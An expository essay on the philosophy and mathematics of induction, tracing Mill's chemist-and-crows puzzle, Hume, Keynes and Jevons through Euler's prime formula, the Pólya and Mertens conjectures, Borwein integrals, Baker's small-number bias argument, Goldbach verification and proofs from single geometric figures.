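# When a Few Observed Cases Justify a General Conclusion: Known Similarity and Repeated Trial

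## Why does one case sometimes suffice when thousands of others do not?

To generalise is to examine some members of a class and draw a conclusion about all of them. Most of what people know about medicines, materials and animals rests on such reasoning, since nobody can examine every patient, every piece of copper or every bird. But the number of cases people want to see first varies enormously, and it is hard to say why. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill illustrated the difficulty with two examples in *A System of Logic*. In the first, a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties. Readers who trust the chemist's accuracy take the description to hold for every sample, on the strength of a single experiment. They would ask for a repetition only if they doubted that the chemist had done the experiment properly, since they accept that one proper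 experiment is conclusive. In the second, every crow anyone has observed since the beginning of the world was black. All those observations would not outweigh the word of one good witness who had caught and examined a grey crow in some half-explored region.

Mill asked why one instance is enough for a chemist to draw a general conclusion, when "myriads of concurring instances" do so little to support one about crows. He wrote that whoever could answer this "has solved the problem of induction."

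Deduction is reasoning in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all human beings are mortal and Madonna is a human being, then Madonna is mortal. The premises already contain this conclusion. Induction is reasoning whose conclusion goes beyond its premises, so the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. The simplest form is enumerative induction, such as concluding that all crows are black because every examined crow was black. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* adds the condition that the evidence should be plentiful and varied. An examined case that fits the general claim, such as a black crow, is an instance. A case that contradicts the claim is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute any claim about "all". The target population is every case the conclusion covers, which for the crows includes birds in places nobody has visited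 and birds that have not hatched yet.

Part of the contrast between the chemist and the crows comes from this logic of "all". A single genuine counterexample would refute the chemist's claim too, but people would respond differently to a report of one. A sensible person who heard of a grey crow would think it quite possible, whereas a chemist who heard that a sample of the new substance had behaved differently would first suspect that the sample was impure or was some other substance.

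Mill's second pair of examples shows this more clearly. Europeans believed for some three thousand years that all swans were white, without one known exception, until they found black ones. People also believe that all men's heads grow above their shoulders, although the Roman naturalist Pliny reported men whose heads grow beneath them. The old evidence against black swans was therefore, if anything, slightly more unanimous than the evidence against such men. Yet most people would rightly find black swans easier to believe in, so counting instances cannot explain the difference.

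Mill's explanation was that the colours of animals are less constant than the general plan of their anatomy, and that people know this from experience of other animals. They can therefore use what they have learnt about a whole class of regularities to judge how far to trust any one regularity within it. This seems correct, but it gives no rule for deciding which wider class a new regularity belongs to. Mill wrote that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description." He defined induction as extending a finding to everything that resembles the examined cases in the "material circumstances", but at that stage of the book he put off the question of what makes a circumstance material.

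### Hume's problem

The phrase "problem of induction" now usually refers to a more radical difficulty, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume set out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Any step from examined to unexamined cases relies on the principle that the unexamined ones resemble the examined ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Experience cannot prove the principle either, because every argument from experience already assumes it, so the proof would be circular. Hume concluded that we move from past cases to new ones by habit rather than by argument, though he did not recommend that anyone give up the habit. In her Stanford Encyclopedia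 of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Induction*, the philosopher Leah Henderson surveys the replies since then and finds no agreement. Some philosophers have offered solutions, and a significant number accept that there is none.

This problem applies equally to the chemist and the crow-watcher, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Solving it would not explain the difference either, because someone who grants that nature is uniform still has to find out where. Nobody expects next year's rain and sunshine to come in the same order as this year's, as Mill pointed out, and nobody thinks the laws of nature have failed when they don't.

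Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that people may learn the cause of something "merely by one experiment", provided they make it with judgment and first remove all foreign and superfluous circumstances. But he had just argued that such beliefs come from habit, and nobody forms a habit from one occurrence. He answered that "many millions" of earlier experiments have accustomed people to a broader principle, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, and that this principle supports the conclusion they draw from the new case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an experimenter who wants to rule out a factor present in one run has to repeat the experiment without it. The decisive experiment is therefore usually the last of a series, and it too depends on earlier cases.

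In the *Enquiry*, Hume observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects all eggs to taste the same because they look alike. He held that we become confident about any particular kind of event only after a long run of uniform trials. But he could neither find nor imagine any reasoning that would draw from a hundred trials a conclusion it would not draw from one, if the hundred were no different from the first.

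One reply is that the hundred eggs do differ from one another, and should. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, held that a new instance is valuable only because it may reduce the unessential resemblances among the cases examined. A hundred eggs from one hen in one season have the hen and her feed in common, and either could be the reason they taste alike. Eggs from a hundred farms share much less. If they taste alike too, the hen and her feed no longer explain the similarity, and it is more likely that they taste alike because they are eggs. On this view, the number of cases matters only because a larger collection usually contains more variety.

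### Jevons's two series

The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, in *The Principles of Science*, a book whose first preface bears the date December 1873, took the question into arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. He asked his readers to look at six numbers:

5, 15, 35, 45, 65, 95

They all end in five, and five divides each of them exactly. Does five divide every number that ends in five? Then he offered six more:

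7, 17, 37, 47, 67, 97

These numbers all end in seven and are all prime, meaning they are divisible only by one and themselves. Is every number that ends in seven prime? The evidence looks the same as it did for the rule about five, since each list has six instances, no exceptions, and the same gaps between the numbers. But the rule about five is always true, while the rule about seven fails at 27, which is three times nine, and again at 57 and 117.

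The first rule can be proved from decimal notation, in which every digit except the last counts tens, hundreds or higher powers of ten. A number that ends in five therefore equals 10*k* + 5, where *k* is the number formed by the other digits. This is 5 × (2*k* + 1), a multiple of five whatever *k* may be. Jevons gave 376,685,975 as an example of a number that nobody would have tested. It equals 5 × 75,337,195, but we can tell from the proof that it is a multiple of five without doing the division.

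One version of the proof resembles the chemist's reasoning. Two numbers with the same last digit differ by a multiple of ten, and so by a multiple of five. If five divides one, it therefore divides the other. A reader who knows this can conclude from 15 alone that five divides every number ending in five, and the other five numbers on the list add no further support.

The same argument fails for numbers that end in seven. A last digit of seven guarantees that neither two nor five divides the number, but it doesn't rule out three. The number 10*k* + 7 equals (9*k* + 6) + (*k* + 1), and three always divides the first bracket, so three divides the whole whenever it divides *k* + 1. That happens at every third value of *k*, which gives 27, 57, 87, 117 and so on without end. Numbers that end in seven share a feature, but that feature doesn't determine whether they are prime.

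The second list is a little unfair as an example of patient testing, because it includes only the six primes among the ten numbers below 100 that end in seven, and omits 27, 57, 77 and 87. Anyone who tested the numbers in order from 7 would have reached a counterexample, 27, on the third try. So the list also illustrates a more common danger, which is that instances picked because they fit a rule do not test it. Jevons had a better example for his main purpose in Euler's formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which gives a prime for each of the first forty values of *x*, with no picking, and then fails on the next.

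### Two grounds for generalising

With the fives and the chemist's substance, the reasoner has a reason, other than the number of instances, for holding that the unexamined cases match the examined ones in whatever determines the property. This ground for generalizing is known similarity, and the sevens and the crows lack it. It can rest on a proof, as with the fives, or on empirical evidence, as with the chemist, who relies on long experience that samples of one pure substance behave alike (Mill connected this with his doctrine of natural kinds). The other ground is repeated trial, which means examining case after case and counting the successes and failures. Most people have only repeated trial to go on with crows.

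When cases are known to be similar, one case can justify a conclusion about the rest, but only about properties that the similarity determines. Eggs have similar shapes and shells, but neither determines how an egg tastes. Repeated trial requires no theory of which properties determine others, but a run of successes may have missed the exceptions. Mill held that we can rely on such a run only if we have reason to believe that we would have known of any exceptions. Europeans who had seen only the swans of the known world did not meet this condition. When it is met, he thought, simple enumeration can in some remarkable cases amount practically to proof.

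Jevons would not go so far. He maintained that no finite number of instances can ever prove a general law, or even give certain knowledge of one further instance. The prime formula failed after forty successes, and another formula could fail after forty million. He cited the mathematician Charles Babbage, who had pointed out that a machine could be built to produce a regular series of numbers for a vast number of steps and then break the pattern at any point its maker chose. Jevons thought the use of instances was to suggest laws that someone may then prove. Newton found the binomial theorem, the rule for expanding powers of a sum, by studying the pattern in a few rows of figures. He checked particular results by multiplication but did not prove the theorem, and leading mathematicians of the following century were still looking for a proof.

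Outside mathematics, proof is usually unavailable, and the two grounds tend to work together. In another of Jevons's examples, someone who hears a clock tick five thousand times without a break concludes that a regular mechanism is producing the sound, and expects more ticks as long as nothing alters the mechanism. The ticks are repeated trials, and they support a claim of similarity, that the same mechanism will be at work in the next minute as in the last. The expectation of more ticks rests on that claim. Jevons thought that all inductive inference has this form and that particular cases alone support no conclusion beyond themselves. If he was right, repeated trial is never a fully separate ground, only a way of gathering evidence for similarity when no quicker way is available. That may be too strong, since a person can sensibly bet that the next crow will be black without any idea of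 what makes crows black. But even this bet assumes that the next crow comes from much the same stock as the earlier ones, which is a modest claim of similarity.

An inference from known similarity fails if the things compared are not in fact alike, and Jevons gave an example from chemistry. Having once seen nitric acid fail to dissolve a piece of gold, he said, he could be certain that it would never dissolve gold, provided the later metal and acid really were the same as the first. The remaining doubt is whether the yellow metal on the bench is gold, not whether gold behaves consistently. Chemists long mistook caesium and rubidium for potassium, and anything they inferred about potassium from those samples rested on a similarity that did not exist. Mill's readers, who would question only whether the chemist had done the experiment properly, also had reason to ask whether the next bottle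 with the same label holds the same substance.

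## How can a pattern in numbers hold for millions of cases and then fail?

Arithmetic is a good place to study repeated trial because the usual explanations for a failed generalisation don't apply. A number can't be an impure sample, and anyone who doubts an observation can redo the sum. If a pattern holds for the first million cases and breaks later, the generalisation was false even though all million observations were correct.

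### Euler's forty primes

The formula that Jevons borrowed from the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler is

*f*(*n*) = *n*² + *n* + 41

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives 41 at *n* = 0, and then 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71, with each gap two larger than the one before. Every value is prime up to *n* = 39, which gives 1,601. Only about one in six of the whole numbers up to 1,601 is prime, so forty in a row looks like much more than luck. But *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and *n* = 41 gives 1,763, which is 41 × 43. The next two values are prime, but *n* = 44 gives 2,021, which is 43 × 47.

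The first value, *f*(0) = 41, and the form of the expression are enough to show that the formula will fail, without testing forty cases. If *n* is 41, then 41 divides *n*², *n* and the final 41, so it divides their sum. The sum is larger than 41, so it is composite, meaning that it has factors other than itself and one.

The same reasoning rules out every non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A polynomial is a sum of powers of *n*, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Suppose *f* is a polynomial of this kind and *f*(*n*) is a prime *p*. Replacing *n* with *n* + *kp*, where *k* is any whole number, changes each power of *n* by a multiple of *p*. So *f*(*n* + *kp*) differs from *f*(*n*) by a multiple of *p*, and since *f*(*n*) is *p*, *p* divides *f*(*n* + *kp*) for every *k*. The only prime divisible by *p* is *p* itself, and a polynomial whose highest power is *d* can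 equal *p* at most *d* times. Since there are infinitely many choices of *k*, the formula must give infinitely many values that aren't prime. In Euler's case *f*(1) = 43, so 43 divides *f*(44).

This is a very strong inference from known similarity. If two values of *n* leave the same remainder when divided by 41, then 41 divides *f*(*n*) for both or for neither, so checking one value settles whether 41 divides *f*(*n*) for infinitely many others.

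Euler's formula gives a long run of primes because factorisation is unique in a number system related to it. Factorisation is unique when numbers break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. For example, 12 breaks down only into 2 × 2 × 3. Number theorists also use larger systems that include the square root of some negative number, and in many of these factorisation is not unique. In the system with √−5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. The system related to Euler's formula contains √−163, where 163 is 4 × 41 − 1, and factorisation there is still unique.

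Let *w* be (1 + √−163)/2 and let *v* be (1 − √−163)/2. Their sum is 1 and their product is 41, so *n*² + *n* + 41 equals (*n* + *w*)(*n* + *v*). Suppose this value were composite for some *n* no greater than 39. It is below 41², so it would have a prime factor *p* smaller than 41. This *p* would divide the product of the two brackets without dividing either one. Where factorisation is unique, that can happen only if *p* itself factorises in the larger system. But the ordinary primes that factorise there all have the form *a*² + *ab* + 41*b*², with *b* not zero, and the smallest number of that form is 41. So no such *p* exists, and the value is prime. At *n* = 40 the argument no longer applies, because the value is 41² and its prime factor is 41 itself.

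Georg Rabinowitsch proved in 1913 that *n*² + *n* + *q* is prime for every *n* from 0 to *q* − 2 exactly when the number system built on √(1 − 4*q*) has unique factorisation. Kurt Heegner showed in 1952 that this happens only when *q* is 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 or 41, in a proof with minor flaws that others later repaired. So anyone who took the forty primes in a row from *n*² + *n* + 41 as a sign of some underlying reason was right, but would have been wrong to assume that the reason covered every *n*.

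### Failures that came later

Pierre de Fermat believed that 2ᵐ + 1 is prime whenever *m* is a power of two. The first five cases, with *m* equal to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, give the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. In 1732 Euler found that the sixth, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417. Trying every prime in turn would have taken more than a hundred divisions to reach 641. But any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 64, and only four primes smaller than 641 are (193, 257, 449 and 577). Fermat's pattern had only five cases to support it, and its numbers grow so fast that the sixth was already awkward to check by hand.

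The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya had checked many more cases of a conjecture he published in 1919. It concerns how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Pólya conjectured that, for any point from 2 onwards, at least half the numbers up to that point have an odd number of prime factors. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), the philosopher Alan Baker calls the case an unusually pure example of enumerative induction, since Pólya had checked up to 1,500 and found no exception. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, without identifying a number at which it fails. R. S. Lehman found one in 1960, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the first failure is at 906,150,257.

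The numerical evidence all supported the conjecture, but the theoretical evidence was mixed. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors, namely one, so if the composite numbers split about evenly, numbers with an odd number of prime factors should stay in the majority. But Baker notes that the conjecture also implied certain exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the distribution of primes, and mathematicians thought such relations unlikely.

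A pattern in the number of primes up to *x* holds for even longer. The logarithmic integral, which is the area under the curve 1/ln *t* between 2 and *x*, approximates this number very well. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the integral is about 78,627. Except at a few very small values of *x*, the integral was larger wherever anyone compared the two. J. E. Littlewood nevertheless proved in the 1910s that the order must eventually reverse. *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau 2021) gives the current upper bound for the first reversal as about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could count that far by checking one number after another.

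In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture by showing that a counterexample exists, without identifying one. The conjecture concerns a running total in which each whole number counts as 0 if any prime factor occurs more than once, and otherwise as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table of this total up to 10,000 and conjectured that its size always stays below √*n* beyond *n* = 1. Computations after the 1985 proof went as far as 10¹⁶ and still found no exception.

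Number theorists have a fairly good idea why these failures come so late. Apart from its general growth, each of the last three quantities behaves like a constant plus an infinite sum of waves. (For Mertens's total the constant is zero, but the waves usually stay well within his limit of √*n*.) The pattern holds until enough waves happen to peak together. Each wave repeats at regular intervals in the logarithm of *n*, and going from a billion to a billion billion only doubles the logarithm. So the extra cases, though a billion times as numerous, cover no more cycles of each wave than the first billion did.

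Counting cases also exaggerates the evidence when earlier cases guarantee the later ones. Pólya's tally changes by one at each step, so if the odd side leads by 1,000 at some point, the next 1,000 cases will fit the conjecture whatever their prime factors are. Checking those cases does not test the conjecture.

### Predicting where a pattern will break

In 2001 the mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein published a family of integrals whose pattern fails at a point that anyone can find by adding fractions. The area under sin(*x*)/*x* from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(*x*/3)/(*x*/3) leaves the area at exactly π/2, and so does multiplying the result by further factors with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in place of 3. With the next factor, which uses 15, the area falls below π/2 by about 0.000000000023. A person who calculated the area to ten decimal places would see no change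 and would conclude that the pattern still held.

The Fourier transform represents a function as a combination of waves. The transform of the first factor is a flat shelf from −1 to 1 and is zero elsewhere. Multiplying by the factor with 3 replaces each height with the average height within a distance of 1/3. This smooths the edges but leaves the centre unchanged, because the shelf is flat for more than 1/3 on either side. The factor with 5 then averages over a distance of 1/5, which shortens the flat part again. The area under the product of the factors depends only on the height at the centre, so it can't change until the smoothing reaches the centre. That happens when 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ... exceeds 1. The sum is about 0.955 up to 1/13, and adding 1/15 brings it to about 1.022.

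The same reasoning shows where the pattern fails in a related series. If the first factor is sin(2*x*)/*x* instead, the shelf runs from −2 to 2, so the sum of the fractions has to exceed 2 before the area changes. The area stays at π/2 through every factor up to 111 and changes at 113. Someone who knew only the results would see far more confirmations in the second series than in the first, and no warning in either. Adding the fractions shows where each pattern fails without computing any integrals.

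### Too few small numbers

Some patterns fail because they were only coincidences. The mathematician Richard Guy explained why such coincidences occur in *The Strong Law of Small Numbers* (1988): "there aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Mathematicians study a huge variety of sequences, and most of them begin with small numbers, so different sequences are bound to agree for a while.

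A standard illustration is to mark points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside. If no three lines cross at one point, then one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31, not the 32 that almost anyone would predict. The formula is one plus the number of ways of choosing two points plus the number of ways of choosing four, which for six points is 1 + 15 + 15. It has no special connection with doubling and agrees with it only for the first five cases. Similarly, every odd number up to 13 is either a prime or a square, but 15 is neither.

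Guy's law is good advice for anyone who has guessed a rule from five values, but it does much less to explain how Pólya's conjecture could hold for more than 900 million cases and then fail.

### Are all the checked numbers a biased sample?

A broader objection applies to long runs as well as short ones. Every number anyone has tested, or ever will, is small compared with nearly all the numbers that remain. This was the central idea of Baker's *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007). It goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a number's position in the series is "not a matter of indifference like position in space." Frege generally preferred proof to induction wherever proof is possible, a view quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, while Baker asked whether induction over numbers supports anything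 at all.

Baker defined a number as "minute" if people can write it down in ordinary decimal notation, including a single level of powers, so even 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ counts as minute. Every number anyone can check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. A number's size also affects its properties. No number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, whereas 10¹⁰ has twenty, and primes and squares become rarer as numbers get larger. Baker concluded that any sample of checked numbers is unavoidably biased, and that enumerative induction in arithmetic gives no support to a general claim.

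The first part of this argument is hard to deny, but the conclusion is extreme. Pollsters who can only reach people in one town have a biased sample, but most of us would still say they had learnt something about the country. Baker later explained that the conclusion depends on the sample being both unrepresentative and an infinitely small share of the target population. If the sample were representative, one could project the result onto the rest, and if it covered a sizeable share of the numbers, we would at least know that the pattern held for that share.

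### Goldbach's conjecture

The usual example is a conjecture that the Prussian mathematician Christian Goldbach sent to Euler in a letter of 1742. In its modern form, the conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. It was still unproven when *GoldbachGPU* (2026) described the history of attempts to check it. The checks had reached 10,000 in the nineteenth century, and Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi eventually used many computers working together to extend them to 4 × 10¹⁸, covering about two billion billion even numbers without finding an exception. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) reports that this is still the peer-reviewed record.

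Most mathematicians believe the conjecture. On Baker's original view, none of their confidence should come from this record, but they have other reasons. The number 10 is a sum of two primes in two ways (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), 100 in six ways, 1,000 in 28 and a million in 5,402. The count goes up and down from one even number to the next, but it generally rises, moving further from the zero that a counterexample would need.

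Paseau sets out a rough argument for expecting the trend to continue. There are about *N*/ln *N* primes up to *N*, so the number of pairs of these primes grows in proportion to (*N*/ln *N*)². Each pair of odd primes adds up to one of the roughly *N* even numbers up to 2*N*. The average number of pairs per even number is therefore proportional to *N*/(ln *N*)², which keeps growing. This isn't a proof, because a particular even number could still have no pairs. But it suggests that any counterexample would be small, and people have checked the small cases.

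Mathematicians have also proved a weaker version of the conjecture, that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved in the 1930s that this holds for all sufficiently large odd numbers. An early estimate put the threshold at 3 raised to the power 3¹⁵, a number with more than six million digits. Harald Helfgott proved the full statement in 2013. Once a theorem like Vinogradov's covers everything beyond some point, checking small cases is much more useful, because only finitely many cases remain.

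Checking many numbers provides far fewer tests of the conjecture that all perfect numbers are even than of Goldbach's conjecture. A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3. Only three numbers up to 1,000 are perfect (6, 28 and 496), so checking all thousand tests the conjecture only three times. Mathematicians have also proved that any odd perfect number must be larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so the early cases could not have refuted the conjecture and provide very little evidence for it.

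Goldbach's conjecture therefore doesn't decide whether Baker was right about enumeration on its own, because a person who gives no weight to the count of successes can accept all the other reasons for believing the conjecture. The conjecture does show that a sample of small numbers need not be misleading in the direction Baker feared. A slight complication is that the evidence for the rising trend comes partly from checked cases. Paseau doesn't regard this as a vicious circle unless one has already decided to reject all enumerative induction.

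### Replies to Baker

Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman objected that scientists are in the same position. Every physical event anyone has observed is close to us in space and time, yet physicists generalise to the rest of the universe. Baker replied that closeness to us depends on where we are, and that nobody has a prior reason to think it changes how matter behaves. Smallness is a property of the number itself, and we already know it makes a difference. This seems a fair answer, and it is consistent with how chemists reason, since they too rely on knowing which differences between samples matter.

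William D'Alessandro argued against the claim that minute numbers differ from the rest. Baker's only example of a pattern that might hold for every minute number and then fail was the comparison of the prime count with the logarithmic integral. The example no longer worked once mathematicians had shown that the first failure comes by about 10³¹⁶, which is a minute number. Baker accepted that his definition had been too broad.

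Paseau argued that critics of relying on small cases often fail to distinguish several complaints, which he compared to complaints about a vaccine trial in which every participant is under ten. One critic might think that older participants always provide better evidence. Another might think that young children are a special case and that any group of adults would do. A third might object only that the participants are all close in age, and would object equally to a trial on people in their thirties. Paseau thinks Baker's 2007 position was closest to the third.

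He then used probability to test these views. Let *p*₀ be a person's degree of confidence that the conjecture holds for 0, *p*₁ the same for 1 given that it held for 0, and so on. The infinite product *p*₀ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... is then the person's confidence in the whole conjecture. Suppose each number seems riskier than the last, as the first critic claims. Then every factor after *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₁, which is itself less than one, so the product is zero, and no finite number of successes could raise it. For the person to give the conjecture any chance, the factors must approach one. Any case the person doubts must therefore seem riskier than all but finitely many of the others.

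Paseau's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that larger numbers are always the better test, though such a person could accept the consequence and assign every untested conjecture a probability of zero. The argument is less reassuring about the cases people have actually checked, because "all but finitely many" allows for a great many exceptions. A person could consistently see a serious risk of an exception at every number between a billion and 10³¹⁶ and very little risk beyond. That would have been sensible for the logarithmic integral. Paseau concludes that the demand for variety survives his argument, but that the other two complaints are much weakened.

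Baker has since changed his mind. He still thinks that samples of small numbers are biased, but *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* argues that the bias makes them better evidence. He compares this to testing a proposed limit on human strength. A thousand professional athletes are a very unrepresentative sample of humanity, but if none of them exceeds the limit, that is stronger evidence for it than the same result from a thousand people chosen at random.

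The first thousand numbers are supposed to be like the athletes. They include primes, squares, perfect numbers and Fibonacci numbers (the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each term is the sum of the previous two), while a stretch of a thousand much larger numbers may contain none of these. They also include the smallest member of almost every interesting class, and rare combinations such as 144, the largest number that is both a square and a Fibonacci number. General claims often fail for such numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to exclude 2, the smallest even number and the only even prime. Baker adds that mathematicians start with the smallest numbers and rarely bother to sample larger ones at random, even when that would be easy. This last point is weaker because, as he acknowledges, small numbers also take the least work to check.

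Baker's new argument works well for claims that would fail because of some special property of a single number. If a claim fails for squares, a square among the first thousand numbers will probably reveal it. This is close to Keynes's view that new instances are valuable for their variety, and it explains how a thousand small numbers could be better evidence than a million similar large ones. Baker claims only that such a sample gives some support, enough to make it reasonable to look for a proof. He points out that Pólya could have had such support for a conjecture that turned out to be false.

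Pólya's conjecture is nevertheless an awkward example for Baker. It failed because a running total had drifted far enough, not because 906,150,257 has some rare property that smaller numbers lack, and no amount of variety among the first thousand numbers would have tested for that drift. The Mertens conjecture and the logarithmic integral are similar. Baker makes an exception for claims that become riskier as numbers grow, such as the claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. The first counterexample is 87,539,319, and a mathematician could have expected one sooner or later, because larger numbers have more cubes below them to combine.

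## When do a few checked cases prove a general claim?

Geometers can prove a result for infinitely many figures by reasoning about one. In *Elementary Lessons in Logic* (1918 edition), Jevons used the example of the fifth proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which states that if a triangle has two equal sides (an isosceles triangle), the angles opposite those sides are also equal. The reader follows an argument about a single triangle and then believes the result for every isosceles triangle, whether it is microscopic or has sides that reach the furthest stars. Jevons admitted that this might seem the most imperfect induction possible, yet everyone accepts that it gives certain knowledge.

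There is a shorter proof than Euclid's that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Let ABC be a triangle with AB equal to AC. If we turn it over and lay it back down with A in the same place, AB lies where AC was and AC where AB was. The sides are equal and the angle between them hasn't changed, so the triangle fits its old outline exactly. The angle at B now covers the old angle at C, so the two are equal. This argument uses the equality of the two sides, but not their length or the size of the angle at A, so it applies word for word to any other isosceles triangle.

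Jevons called the length and the angle accidental circumstances. He thought the proof is general because we know with certainty that all isosceles triangles are exactly alike in the qualities the proof depends on. We know this by definition, since a triangle whose sides turn out to be slightly unequal was never isosceles and so can't be an exception. He concluded that where we can see such a likeness between cases, "a single instance proves a general and certain rule".

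Mill denied that the instance proves anything. His example was the theorem that the three angles of a triangle ABC add up to two right angles. In the proof, a line through C parallel to AB forms angles equal to those at A and B on either side of the angle at C, and the three together make a straight line. Mill held that we believe this of other triangles "for the same reason which proved it to be true of ABC", and not because it is true of ABC. He suggested the name "induction by parity of reasoning" for people who insisted on calling this induction, but he thought the word didn't really apply. Jevons replied that he could not see the force of Mill's reasons at all.

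Mill seems to have been right about the triangle. Someone who measures the angles of ABC with a protractor and gets 180 degrees has examined the same triangle as the geometer, but has very little reason to expect the same total from a triangle of another shape. The geometer is more confident entirely because of the proof.

### When the drawing misleads

A proof about one figure covers the others only if it uses nothing peculiar to that figure, and this is easy to get wrong. A well-known false proof concludes that every triangle is isosceles. In any triangle ABC, let the bisector of angle A meet the perpendicular bisector of BC at O. Let the perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC meet them at R and Q. Since O is on the bisector of angle A, AR = AQ and OR = OQ. Since O is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, OB = OC. The right-angled triangles ORB and OQC are therefore congruent, so RB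 = QC. Adding these lengths gives AR + RB = AQ + QC, which seems to mean that AB = AC.

Only the last step is wrong, because it assumes that R lies between A and B and Q lies between A and C, as in a careless sketch. When AB and AC differ in length, one of these points lies on its side of the triangle and the other lies beyond the end of its side. For example, if AB is 6 and AC is 4, then AR and AQ are both 5 and RB and QC are both 1, so AB is 5 + 1 but AC is 5 − 1.

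A proof with this fault can also have a true conclusion. To show that a triangle's area is half its base times its height, a teacher may drop a perpendicular from the top corner to the base and treat each part as half a rectangle. But if the triangle leans so far that its top corner is beyond the end of the base, the perpendicular misses the base and doesn't split the triangle in two. The formula still holds, but the proof has to subtract one right-angled triangle from another.

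Geometers can prove a general claim about figures by finding out how many kinds of figure there are and proving the claim for each. Mill described such a proof about the curves that a plane makes when it cuts a cone. Geometers can prove separately that a straight line meets a circle, an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola in at most two points. They can also prove that a plane cuts a cone in no other curve (leaving aside planes through the cone's tip). Together with that result, the four proofs establish the claim for all such curves, although there are infinitely many.

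### Points on a circle

Mathematicians who have calculated enough terms of a series to see its law often fill in later terms without calculating them. Mill thought they did so only when they could see in advance that the later terms must arise in the same way as the earlier ones, and he noted that people who did so without such grounds had sometimes made mistakes. For example, when straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, the number of regions inside it doubles with each added point up to the fifth, but the sixth brings the total to 31 instead of 32.

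We can see why by drawing the chords one at a time, starting with an empty circle, which is one region. The earlier chords cut each new chord into pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. A new chord therefore adds one region, plus one more for each point where it crosses earlier chords. As long as no three chords cross at the same interior point, the total is one, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings.

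Each pair of points gives one chord. Each set of four points gives one crossing, because the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross once, while its sides don't cross inside the circle. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, then the number of regions is

*R*(*n*) = 1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4)

The condition about crossings matters because the three long diagonals of a regular hexagon all meet at the centre, so six evenly spaced points give only 30 regions.

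C(*n*, 4) is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, so the formula is a polynomial of degree four, with *n*⁴ as its highest power. Anyone who knows the degree can get 31 from the first five values without more geometry, by taking the differences between neighbouring values, then the differences between those, and so on. The numbers in bold follow from the rest.

| | |
|---|---|
| Regions | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, **31** |
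| First differences | 1, 2, 4, 8, **15** |
| Second differences | 1, 2, 4, **7** |
| Third differences | 1, 2, **3** |
| Fourth differences | 1, **1** |

Taking differences lowers the degree of a polynomial by one, because the highest powers cancel. The fourth differences of a polynomial of degree four are therefore all the same. The first five values give one fourth difference, 1, so the next is also 1. Working back up the table gives 2 + 1 = 3, then 4 + 3 = 7, 8 + 7 = 15 and 16 + 15 = 31, the value for six points. The same steps give 57 for seven points and 99 for eight.

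In general, *d* + 1 values fix a polynomial of degree at most *d*. Suppose two such polynomials agree at *d* + 1 points. Their difference also has degree at most *d*, and it is zero at all *d* + 1 points. A polynomial of degree at most *d* that is not zero everywhere has at most *d* zeros, so the difference must be zero everywhere and the two polynomials are the same.

The number of cases needed depends on how much one knows beforehand. Someone who knows only that the degree is at most five can't predict the sixth value from the first five. The product (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) is zero for the first five values of *n* and 120 for the sixth, so adding 1/120 of it to the true formula leaves the first five values alone and turns 31 into 32. Someone who knows more than the degree needs fewer than five values. If the count must be a constant, plus a fixed amount for each pair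 of points, plus a fixed amount for each set of four, then the counts for one, two and four points are enough. The count for one point is 1, so the constant is 1. The count for two points is 2, so a pair adds 1. The count for four points is 8 = 1 + 6 + 1, so a set of four also adds 1. Proving that the count has this form is most of the work of finding the formula.

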